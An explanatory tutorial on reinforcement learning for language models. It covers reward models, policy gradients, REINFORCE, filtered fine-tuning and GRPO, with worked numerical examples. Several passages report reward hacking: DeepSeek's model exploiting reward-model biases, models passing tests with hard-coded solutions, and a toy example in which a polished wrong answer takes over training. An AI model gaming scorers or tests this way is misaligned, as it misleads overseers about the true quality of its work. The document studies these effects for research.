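# Reinforcement learning fundamentals for research on reward hacking and RLHF

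## How a language model is trained with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores instead of worked examples. The system acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Researchers developed the method largely on games and control problems, such as keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it has also been a standard part of training language models.

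A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write an answer, a program samples one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Reinforcement learning is normally the third stage of training. In the first, pretraining, developers fit the model's weights to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B straight after pretraining. Asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model produced the right name and then went on to plant breeders'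 rights and the calendar for 2009. The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of good answers to prompts. The recipe OpenAI published for InstructGPT in 2022 used about 10,000 examples in this stage and 31,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage.

The order of the training stages is a convention. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Reinforcement learning differs from the earlier stages in the kind of information it uses. Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to supply the right token at every position, while reinforcement learning needs only a rating, good or bad, of an answer that the model wrote itself.

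### One training iteration

Training repeats a loop thousands of times: draw prompts, sample answers, score them, and update the weights. R1-Zero is a good example because DeepSeek-AI published the numbers for its training run.

For each update, the developers drew 32 questions from a set of mathematics, coding and logic problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, for a total of 512 answers, each up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 later in the run). A program scored every answer, mainly on whether the final result was correct. The training algorithm then changed the model's weights to make answers that scored above the average for their question more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The updated model then answered the next batch of questions. Over 10,400 updates, the model wrote about 5.3 million scored answers, and its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition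 for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

To save time, DeepSeek-AI had the model write 8,192 answers at a time, then split them at random into 16 batches of 512, one per update. By the sixteenth batch, the weights had already changed fifteen times since the model wrote the answers. Researchers call data *on-policy* when it comes from the current model, but in most large training runs some of the data comes from a slightly older version.

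The model also generates its own training data in this loop. An answer it never samples receives no score, so no update can reinforce that answer directly.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

The standard terms of reinforcement learning predate language models, and Lambert's thermostat example illustrates them simply. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the room's temperature. An *action* is what the system does in that state, here switching the heater on or off. The *reward* is a number that follows the action, for example 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that gives each action's probability in each state. A *rollout*, also called a trajectory or an episode, is one complete run from a starting state to an end.

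The *return* is the sum of rewards from some time t onward, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count toward the return. A reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.9³, or 0.729, to the return if γ = 0.9, and 1 if γ = 1. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find a policy with the highest possible average return over rollouts.

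For a language model, the policy is the model itself, treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. States and actions are less obvious to define, and researchers use two conventions.

| | Thermostat | Each token as an action | Whole answer as one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Room temperature | The prompt and all tokens so far | The prompt |
| Action | Heater on or off | The next token | The complete answer |
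| What follows an action | The room warms or cools | The token joins the text | The rollout ends |
| Reward | At every step | Usually only after the last token | One score |

### Each token as an action, or the whole answer

The token-level convention treats writing as a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of acting in steps. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This holds for text because the state contains everything written so far. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the process formally. The actions are the tokens in the model's vocabulary, each action appends a token to the state, and the rollout stops at a special end-of-sequence token. The transitions are deterministic because the current text and the next token fully determine the new text, whereas the temperature of a room with a thermostat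 also depends on the weather.

The whole-answer convention treats the problem as a *bandit*. The name comes from slot machines, where a player pulls one arm, receives one payout, and the round is over. Here the prompt is the situation, the entire answer is the arm, and the score is the payout. A bandit whose situation varies from round to round is called a contextual bandit. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on checkable tasks amounts to a contextual bandit problem, since the score arrives once per answer and the transitions are trivial.

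The two descriptions fit together because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) · π(y_2|x, y_1) · π(y_3|x, y_1, y_2) · …

If a three-token answer has token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. To make the answer more likely, training has to raise at least one of those token probabilities.

They also share an objective, provided the discount factor γ is 1. The only reward comes at the end, so without discounting, the return from every token equals the answer's score. With γ below 1, the return would depend on the token's position. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 would give the first token of a 1,000-token answer a return of roughly 0.00004, although an opening token can decide whether the whole answer succeeds. This is why, as Lambert reports, virtually all RLHF code sets γ to 1.

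The choice of convention affects how training assigns credit to tokens. Suppose two answers to a prompt score 3 and 1. A whole-answer method might subtract the average of 2 and credit every token of the first answer with +1 and every token of the second with −1, including tokens that had no effect on the result. A token-level method tries to credit each token according to how much it improved the expected result. This gives more detailed information but requires a way to estimate each token's contribution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a corresponding tradeoff in which the bandit framing removes the algorithm's need to explore how its environment behaves but makes feedback sparse.

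Many systems mix the whole-answer and token-by-token views. Classic RLHF, for example, fits its reward to whole answers and then optimizes token by token, which Rafailov and colleagues call a contradiction. The mixture is harmless for a single answer to a single prompt, but it works less well when the model holds a conversation or calls tools, because the next state then depends on what a person types or a program returns. Clay and colleagues leave dialogue out of their analysis for this reason, and Lambert expects that discounting may become relevant again for such agents.

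### Where the reward comes from

A thermostat's reward can be measured directly from the room, but somebody has to build a scorer for written answers. The score that training maximizes is therefore a *proxy reward*, which stands in for *true quality*, meaning what the designers wanted the score to measure.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a *reward model*, a network that training has fitted to people's preferences. People are poor at giving consistent marks out of ten but can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, so developers collect comparisons. They then need a way to turn comparisons into scores, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. It gives each answer a score r(x, y) and assumes that the probability of a judge preferring answer y_c to answer y_r depends only on the difference between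 the scores:

P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. To fit the reward model, developers take a language model, replace its output with a single number, and adjust the weights to minimize the average of this loss over all the comparisons, with y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one:

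Loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

When the reward model scores the chosen answer 3 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.05 and the weights barely change. When it scores the chosen answer 1 point below, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the weights to reverse the order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change it. A reward of 2 from such a model is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

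In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model sometimes compares the answers instead of people. DeepSeek-AI used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare answers for the reward model that measured helpfulness in R1, the successor to R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the developers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They balanced the data so that the chosen answers were not on the whole longer than the rejected ones.

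A second option replaces the fitted score with a language model prompted to grade answers during training. Developers can easily change what this *judge model* rewards by editing its written instructions. Lambert notes that judge models still tend to do worse than dedicated reward models on tests of scoring accuracy. Some developers now train the judge as well. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that grades an answer criterion by criterion against a rubric. The judge was first trained with reinforcement learning, with rewards for matching the median grade of several stronger models.

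When a program can check answers, it can also score them. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and R1-Zero was trained this way. For mathematics, the program compared the number in the answer's final box with the known solution, and for code, it ran test cases. A second, equally weighted reward went to answers that put their reasoning between the required tags.

All of these scorers leave something out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes them as lossy compression, in which answers of very different quality end up with the same score. A reward model reduces many human values to one number and can overrate an authoritative tone or neat formatting, which the answers people liked often had. A judge model's scores miss any flaws that the model fails to detect. A checking program tests the final result exactly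 but doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess with invented working gets the same score as a proof.

### Reward hacking and the reference model

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that leaves true quality unchanged or lowers it. DeepSeek-AI encountered it with the helpfulness reward model just described. As training went on, the reward rose while the model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. The developers concluded that the model was exploiting biases in the reward model, and in the last stage of R1's training they used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps. The evidence is somewhat indirect, since Codeforces measures programming rather than helpfulness, and a model can lose one skill while really improving at another. Still, researchers look for this pattern of rising reward and falling performance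 when checking for reward hacking.

DeepSeek-AI chose checking programs for reasoning tasks because they are harder to fool, but models can still exploit them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites language models that passed a program's tests by writing hard-coded solutions instead of code that works in general. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero on one benchmark of such exploits. The two models share a pretrained base but were trained differently afterwards, so the gap is suggestive and does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

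As a precaution, developers usually keep the policy close to where it started. They save a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the *reference model* π_ref, and measure the policy's distance from it with the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over answers that the policy generates. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that are improbable under the reference model. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the value. RLHF training typically subtracts the divergence, multiplied by a weight β, from the reward.

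### The three-answer example

A made-up example small enough to compute by hand illustrates these quantities. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The honest answer is correct, the weak answer is plainly wrong, and the exploiting answer is also wrong but written in a confident, polished style that the reward model overrates.

| Answer | Probability under the reference model | Proxy reward | True quality |
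|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploiting | 0.01 | 3 | 0 |

Before training, the policy equals the reference model. Its average proxy reward is 0.70 × 1 + 0.29 × 0 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.73, and its average true quality is 0.70. If the rewards come from a Bradley-Terry model, the exploiting answer's lead of 2 over the honest one predicts that people would prefer the exploiting answer in 88% of comparisons.

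Training can raise the average proxy reward, which starts at 0.73, in more than one way. Moving 0.10 of probability from the weak answer to the honest one raises the proxy reward to 0.83 and true quality to 0.80. Moving 0.10 from the honest answer to the exploiting one raises the proxy reward further, to 0.93, but lowers true quality to 0.60. A policy that always gives the exploiting answer earns the highest possible proxy reward, 3, and has a true quality of 0. At the start, however, that answer appears in only 1% of samples and contributes 0.03 to the average reward.

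## The policy gradient: how a reward changes the model's weights

The common algorithms for training language models with reinforcement learning all build on the *policy gradient*, a rule that turns scores into changes to the weights. In the three-answer example, the choice of rule affects whether training makes the honest or the exploiting answer more common, and how fast.

Write θ for all of the model's weights together. For a single prompt x, the average proxy reward is a sum over every possible answer y:

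J(θ) = Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y)

The gradient of J, written ∇J, is a list with one number per weight. Each number is the rate at which J changes as that weight increases. Training multiplies this list by a small number, the *learning rate*, and adds the result to the weights.

### Deriving the formula

A change in the weights alters the probability of an answer but not its reward, so only π needs a derivative:

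∇J = Σ_y r(x, y) · ∇π(y|x)

This sum has too many terms to compute for a real model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible answers of just ten tokens. Training therefore has to estimate the sum from samples, but an average over sampled answers counts each one in proportion to π(y|x), while this sum counts each one in proportion to ∇π(y|x). In *Lecture 3* of a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that ∇π is not a probability distribution, so it can't be sampled from.

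A fact from calculus, the *log-derivative trick*, solves the problem. The derivative of log u is the derivative of u divided by u. Hence ∇log π = ∇π / π, and multiplying both sides by π gives

∇π(y|x) = π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x)

Substituting this into the sum turns it into an ordinary average over the policy's own answers:

∇J = Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) = average of [ r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

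To estimate ∇J, a program samples answers, multiplies each answer's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and averages the results. The estimate leaves out the factor π(y|x) because likely answers already appear more often in the sample. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that statisticians call ∇log π the *score function*, a name unrelated to a reward model's scores.

The reward enters this formula only as a number, so the formula doesn't require knowing how the reward would change if the answer were slightly different. The only condition, given in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), is that the reward must not itself depend on the weights. That paper trains models on random rewards, and the procedure runs without changes. This matters for reward hacking because a reward of 3 that an answer earned through a flaw in the scorer has the same effect on the weights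 as a 3 that it deserved. The model also never receives the reward as an input, which is relevant to whether a model trained this way pursues reward.

For an agent that calls tools, a rollout also contains text that the model did not write. Its probability is a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each response, such as what a search engine returns. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

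log p(rollout) = log p(s_0) + Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t) + Σ_t log p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)

The first and last terms do not depend on the model's weights, so their gradients are zero and only the policy's terms remain. Training therefore does not require a model of how the search engine or the user behaves. For a single written answer, the actions are tokens, and ∇log π(y|x) is the sum of the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities.

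### REINFORCE

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the algorithm that applies this formula directly. After each trial, it changes every weight w by

Δw = α · (r − b) · e

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward, b is a *baseline* subtracted from the reward, and e is the derivative of the log-probability of the sampled output with respect to w. Williams named the algorithm REINFORCE, for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The three factors are α, r − b and e, in that order.

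Williams proved that, with the same learning rate for every weight, the average of these changes equals α times the gradient of the average reward. The paper also covers two cases that fit language models well. In the first, the network is deterministic and randomness enters only at the output, as when a program samples a token from the model's probabilities. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives through a network, then computes e for every weight. In the second, a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, and the algorithm multiplies r − b by the sum of e over all the steps. Williams found this version especially slow because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything before the reward.

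The proof applies to the average update, but any actual update comes from a limited number of samples. Williams noted that even with only two possible actions, a simple version of the algorithm has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one.

### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

The baseline b looks as if it should distort the update, since it changes the number that multiplies every gradient. On average it has no effect. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their total is zero:

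average of ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

Multiplying by a constant b leaves zero, so

average of [ (r − b) · ∇log π(y|x) ] = average of [ r · ∇log π(y|x) ] − b · 0 = ∇J

The baseline b can differ between prompts, but it must not depend on the sampled answer, because the derivation moves b outside the average over answers. Adding 10 to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged, as it does the Bradley-Terry loss.

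The same identity applies in two related cases. A KL penalty counted as part of the reward depends on the weights because it contains log π, but the extra gradient term this creates is −β times the average of ∇log π, which is zero. When an agent earns rewards along the way, the gradient term for each action can leave out the rewards that came before it. The action could not have affected those rewards, so their contribution to its term averages to zero.

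### What the baseline does to the noise

Although the average stays the same, individual estimates can change a great deal. Suppose the policy chooses between answers A and B, with rewards of 11 and 10. A network produces a raw number called a *logit* for each option, and the *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

π(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

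The derivative of log π(y) with respect to the logit z_j is 1 − π(j) if y is option j, and −π(j) otherwise. If A and B each have probability 0.5, the estimates for A's logit are as follows.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Derivative of its log-probability | Estimate without a baseline | Estimate with b = 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | +0.5 | +5.5 | +0.25 |
| B | 10 | −0.5 | −5.0 | +0.25 |
| Average | 10.5 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

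Without a baseline, half of the samples push the policy strongly toward the worse answer. The estimates have a standard deviation of 5.25, so it takes 441 samples to bring the standard error of their average down to 0.25, the size of the true gradient. With the baseline, a single sample of either answer gives the exact gradient. Real problems have far more than two answers, and a baseline never removes all the noise, but the mechanism is the same. When all rewards are positive and b is zero, every sampled answer becomes more likely, whether good or bad, and the policy drifts like a biased random walk.

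The average reward is the usual baseline, though not quite the best one. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) derives the baseline with the least variance, an average that weights each answer's reward by the squared size of its gradient. If the gradients of different tokens are similar in size and point in unrelated directions, this amounts to weighting rewards by answer length. The gain may be small. Williams cites simulations from 1990 in which a variance-minimizing baseline learned only slightly faster than the plain average. Many systems instead train a second network to predict the expected reward and use its prediction as the baseline.

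Baselines may also help for reasons other than reducing noise. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analyses the natural policy gradient, a variant that adjusts each step for how much it changes the policy's probabilities. The paper proves, for this variant only, that the policy converges to the best one with an average-reward baseline, even though the variance is unbounded with or without it. The baseline makes the updates less aggressive, which keeps the best action's probability from vanishing before the policy has sampled it often enough.

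### The formula in code

In a training program, the whole calculation takes a few lines. In the Python library PyTorch, they look roughly like this:

```
answer_logp = (token_logp * is_answer_token).sum(-1)
weight = (reward - baseline).detach()
loss = -(weight * answer_logp).mean()
loss.backward()
```

The first line adds up the log-probabilities that the current model assigns to the tokens of each sampled answer. The second computes r − b and marks it as a constant so that the software does not differentiate it. The third multiplies the two and averages over the batch, with a minus sign because the software minimizes the loss. The last line computes the gradient, which an optimizer then uses to change the weights. The loss serves only to produce the right gradient. Its value does not measure progress, so developers watch the average reward instead.

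`is_answer_token` is a mask that equals 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens in the prompt. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes the same step as starting the sum at the first token of the answer. The mask excludes tokens the policy did not choose, just as the environment terms dropped out of the derivation. An agent's tool outputs need a 0 for the same reason. Otherwise, a high reward would also make the model more likely to write such outputs itself.

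### The first update in the three-answer example

The example is small enough to compute the exact gradient, with no sampling noise. Give each of the three answers its own logit. The average of r · ∇log π then simplifies, for the logit of an answer with probability p and reward r, to

∂J/∂z = p · (r − J)

where J is the current average proxy reward, 0.73 at the start. The last column of the table shows the probabilities after one step with a learning rate of 1.

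| Answer | p | r | r − 0.73 | Gradient p(r − 0.73) | p after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 1 | +0.27 | +0.189 | 0.7754 |
| Weak | 0.29 | 0 | −0.73 | −0.212 | 0.2152 |
| Exploiting | 0.01 | 3 | +2.27 | +0.023 | 0.0094 |

The exploiting answer's reward exceeds the average by more than eight times as much as the honest answer's does, but its logit rises only about an eighth as much because the policy produces it so rarely. Its probability even falls slightly, because the honest answer's logit rises more and the probabilities must add up to 1. The first update therefore improves true quality from 0.70 to 0.78, even though the answer the reward model scores highest is worthless.

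Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derive the same formula and prove that a likely answer with a middling reward can absorb almost all of the probability and delay the highest-scoring answer for an arbitrarily long time, if that answer starts out rare enough. They also found signs of this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy pairs of constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, at the same time. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only full success let it learn both. Some other pairs showed the opposite pattern, so a constraint's starting probability is not the only thing that matters.

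*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) treats REINFORCE's weak push on rare outputs as a defect, because a rare token may be the correct one. But when the rare output is an exploit, the weak push offers temporary protection, because the model learns the exploit more slowly.

### What happens as the exploiting answer becomes more common

Repeating the exact update shows that the protection is temporary. The exploiting answer's probability falls to about 0.56% by step 25, while the honest answer gains most of the probability that the weak answer loses. By about step 50, the honest answer has 98% of the probability and the average proxy reward has reached 1. The honest answer's own reward is also 1, so from then on it scores below average and the updates lower its logit.

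The exploiting answer is still rare at this point, but its gradient, p(3 − J), grows with p, so each gain makes the next one larger. If only the honest and exploiting answers remain, the gradient equals 2p(1 − p), which is 0.02 when p is 1%, 0.18 at 10% and 0.5 at 50%. The exploiting answer's probability, p, returns to 1% around step 70, reaches 10% around step 100, and exceeds 90% before step 110. True quality drops from a peak of 0.98 to below 0.1.

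Shang and colleagues also show that a wrong reward for a very improbable answer hardly affects training. Their guarantee holds for a fixed amount of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the answer has to be at the start. In the example, the mistaken reward of 3 seems to do no harm for 70 steps, then ruins the policy within the next 40.

Real training differs from this calculation in two ways that affect the timing. First, answers don't have separate logits, because they all depend on the same weights. Shang and colleagues' general formula includes an extra term for this, which can raise an answer's probability when the policy samples similar answers that score well. A polished style that earns high rewards on one prompt could spread to others this way. Second, training uses a limited sample of answers. An exploit with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of 16-answer batches,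 and when it does appear, the update raises its probability by far more than the average update would, so when the climb starts depends partly on luck.

*SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict reward hacking before a training run begins, defines the onset of hacking as the first step where at least half of the sampled rollouts exploit the reward. By that definition, onset in the example comes around step 105, after the average reward and true quality have risen together for many steps. *SimHack* reports that onset in real runs varies even between repetitions of the same training recipe.

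## Fine-tuning on filtered samples and its relation to policy gradients

Many developers train a model on rewards without computing a policy gradient. They sample the model's answers to a set of prompts, discard the bad ones, and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the rest. In Patel's version, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a person or a preference model ranks them, and the model trains on the top answer as if it were a human-written example. The method saves labour because people find it easier to pick the best of several answers than to write a good one.

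*Best-of-n sampling* keeps the highest-scoring of n sampled answers. It can also be used without any training, to choose which answer a user sees. Papers on language models often call it rejection sampling, but *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes the two. In statistics, rejection sampling draws from one distribution and accepts each draw with a probability chosen so that the accepted draws follow a target distribution. Keeping every answer that a checker marks correct fits this definition, with the policy's distribution restricted to those answers as the target. Best-of-n sampling differs because it always keeps one of the n answers, however good or bad they are.

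*Expert iteration* repeats the cycle, with the improved model writing the next round's answers. STaR (2022) and ReST (2023) are well-known versions. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that STaR restarts from the original pretrained model in every round and takes only one answer per problem. For difficult problems, it puts the correct answer in the prompt and has the model write reasoning that leads there. RAFT, another version, samples several answers per problem and continues training the current model. Expert iteration is still used to train agents. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes computer-use agents that train on their own verified runs. Each round restarts from the same base model and uses all the runs collected so far, and a final stage of reinforcement learning follows.

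### One gradient with different data and weights

All of these methods change the model's weights in proportion to

average over the training answers of [ w(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

They differ in where the answers come from, what scores them, and how the score becomes the weight w. For comparison, the table includes GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero.

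| Method | Who wrote the answers | New answers | What scores them | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | People or another model | Never | Whoever selected the data | 1 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | The model before this training | Once | A checker, judge or reward model | 1 if accepted, otherwise 0 |
| Expert iteration | The model at the start of the round | Every round | The same | 1 if accepted, otherwise 0 |
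| REINFORCE | The current policy | Every update | The same | r − b |
| GRPO | The current policy or a recent copy | Every update or every few | The same | (r − group average) / group standard deviation |

The source of the answers limits what the model can learn. A person can write an answer that the model would never have produced, and fine-tuning on it will make that answer more likely. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers mostly reinforces what is already likely, as *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) notes.

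Even fine-tuning on human-written answers has the form of a policy gradient. For a written answer y*,

∇log π(y*|x) = average over y sampled from π of [ R(y) · ∇log π(y|x) ], where R(y) = 1/π(y*|x) if y = y*, and 0 otherwise

On average, fine-tuning on y* is REINFORCE with a reward for reproducing y* exactly. The reward is one divided by the model's probability of y*, so an answer with a probability of one in a million gets a reward of a million. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that this implicit reward may be why fine-tuned models generalize worse than models trained with reinforcement learning. They propose multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability, which offsets the division.

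### When filtering equals REINFORCE

Suppose a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Let A be the set of accepted answers and q the probability that the policy produces one of them:

q = Σ_{y in A} π(y|x)

Without a baseline, the REINFORCE gradient keeps only the accepted answers, because all the others are multiplied by zero:

average of [ r · ∇log π(y|x) ] = Σ_{y in A} π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_{y in A} ∇π(y|x) = ∇q

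Now filter instead. Among fresh samples that pass the checker, the answer y appears with probability π(y|x)/q. Supervised fine-tuning on them is maximum likelihood, meaning that it adjusts the weights to make the given answers as probable as possible. Its average gradient is

Σ_{y in A} [π(y|x)/q] · ∇log π(y|x) = ∇q / q = ∇log q

For a single prompt, the filtering update is the REINFORCE update multiplied by 1/q, so the two point in the same direction. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) uses this calculation to show that REINFORCE performs gradient ascent on q, while filtering performs it on log q.

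With one prompt, the factor works like a larger learning rate, but with many prompts it changes how much each one counts. A prompt the model solves half the time has a factor of 2, and one it solves 1% of the time has a factor of 100. In practice the contrast is smaller, because a prompt gives no update when none of its sampled answers is accepted. Averaged over all batches, including those with no update, the factor is (1 − (1 − q)^M)/q, where q is the probability that the model solves the prompt and M is the number of samples per prompt. With 16 samples, it is about 15 for the 1% prompt.

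This factor appears when the code averages the accepted answers separately for each prompt. If the code instead pools the accepted answers from all prompts into one dataset, each prompt contributes in proportion to q, which cancels the factor, and the first update matches REINFORCE up to a single constant. Easy prompts then dominate the dataset. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) pooled correct answers to 100 counting problems, 34 of them hard for the model, and only 595 of the 7,961 answers came from hard problems.

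Researchers disagree about whether the extra weight on hard prompts is desirable. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes log q the explicit goal and treats standard reinforcement learning as a first-order approximation to it. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the full expansion:

∇log q = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Here pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, so the first term is the REINFORCE gradient. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm, because a flexible enough model maximizes either objective by giving only accepted answers. They grant that the choice may affect the course of training, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports large differences there.

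### Old samples and the lower bound

The equality holds for one update on fresh samples. After that update, the policy has changed, so the stored answers come from an older distribution μ.

 A second or third pass over the same data (an *epoch*) has this problem even when the samples were fresh at the start. Fine-tuning on old samples still has a guarantee, which follows from the fact that 1 + log u is never greater than u. If no reward is negative,

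J = Σ_y μ(y|x) · [π(y|x)/μ(y|x)] · r(x, y) ≥ Σ_y μ(y|x) · r(x, y) · [1 + log( π(y|x)/μ(y|x) )]

The right-hand side depends on the current weights only through Σ μ · r · log π, the reward-weighted log-likelihood of the stored answers. With 0/1 rewards, this is the objective of filtered fine-tuning, so raising that objective raises a lower bound on the average reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025) make this argument in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*.

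The bound is exact when π equals μ and loosens as they diverge. If an accepted answer becomes ten times as likely, its contribution to the true objective grows 10 times, but its contribution to the bound grows only 3.3 times. Fine-tuning on old data therefore gives too little weight to further improvement, and sampling again from the current model makes the bound exact again. Qin and Springenberg instead tighten the bound by reweighting the stored answers, and report 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, competitive with more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithms.

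### Filtering compared with GRPO in experiments

Xiong and colleagues trained two models on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. Each iteration used 1,024 prompts, with four new answers sampled for each. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
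| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Only if another answer was right | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ adds a correction for slightly old samples and a limit on the size of updates, which bring filtering within a point of GRPO. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 iterations. By then the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are, had dropped sharply, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that wrong answers help keep the policy exploring.

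Training on wrong answers was harmful on prompts where all four samples failed. REINFORCE used rewards of +1 and −1 with no baseline, so it lowered the probability of all four answers. If the model almost never solves a prompt, these updates average nearly zero over fresh samples and add mostly noise. Removing the prompts where every sample failed gave the largest improvement over plain REINFORCE. GRPO already ignores them because each answer's reward equals the group average.

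Chaudhry found a much larger gap. On the counting problems, GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 67.3% to 77.8%, while filtered fine-tuning on the same prompts left it at 66.9%. This gap appeared even though Chaudhry picked the best of nine training configurations for filtering and tried only one for GRPO. The gap was still 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other prompt sets where both methods drew 19,200 samples.

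The two results are compatible, because Chaudhry's filter sampled from the base model once, while GRPO drew new samples 300 times. Three rounds of expert iteration closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. This is weak evidence, because re-evaluating a model on a different machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, and the experiment covers only one synthetic task. The remaining gap combines the effects of wrong answers, more frequent sampling and a higher learning rate.

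### Negative weights on old data

Filtering gives rejected answers a weight of zero, whereas a negative weight makes them less likely. Negative weights are safe on fresh samples, because an answer that has become rare seldom appears in the data again, but in stored samples the same answer keeps appearing and training keeps lowering its probability.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, analyse this case with rewards of +1 and −1. Plain REINFORCE on data from μ maximizes

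Σ_{good y} μ(y) · log π(y) − Σ_{bad y} μ(y) · log π(y)

The first sum is at most zero, but the second part has no upper limit because −log π(y) grows without bound as π(y) approaches zero. In the three-answer example, suppose the weak answer has a reward of −1 and the model trains on stored samples from the reference model. As the weak answer's probability approaches zero, the gradient on its logit approaches −0.29, so the logit keeps falling at a steady rate. With fresh samples, the gradient would shrink to zero. In a real model, answers share weights, so pushing some logits down indefinitely eventually damages the rest of the model's output.

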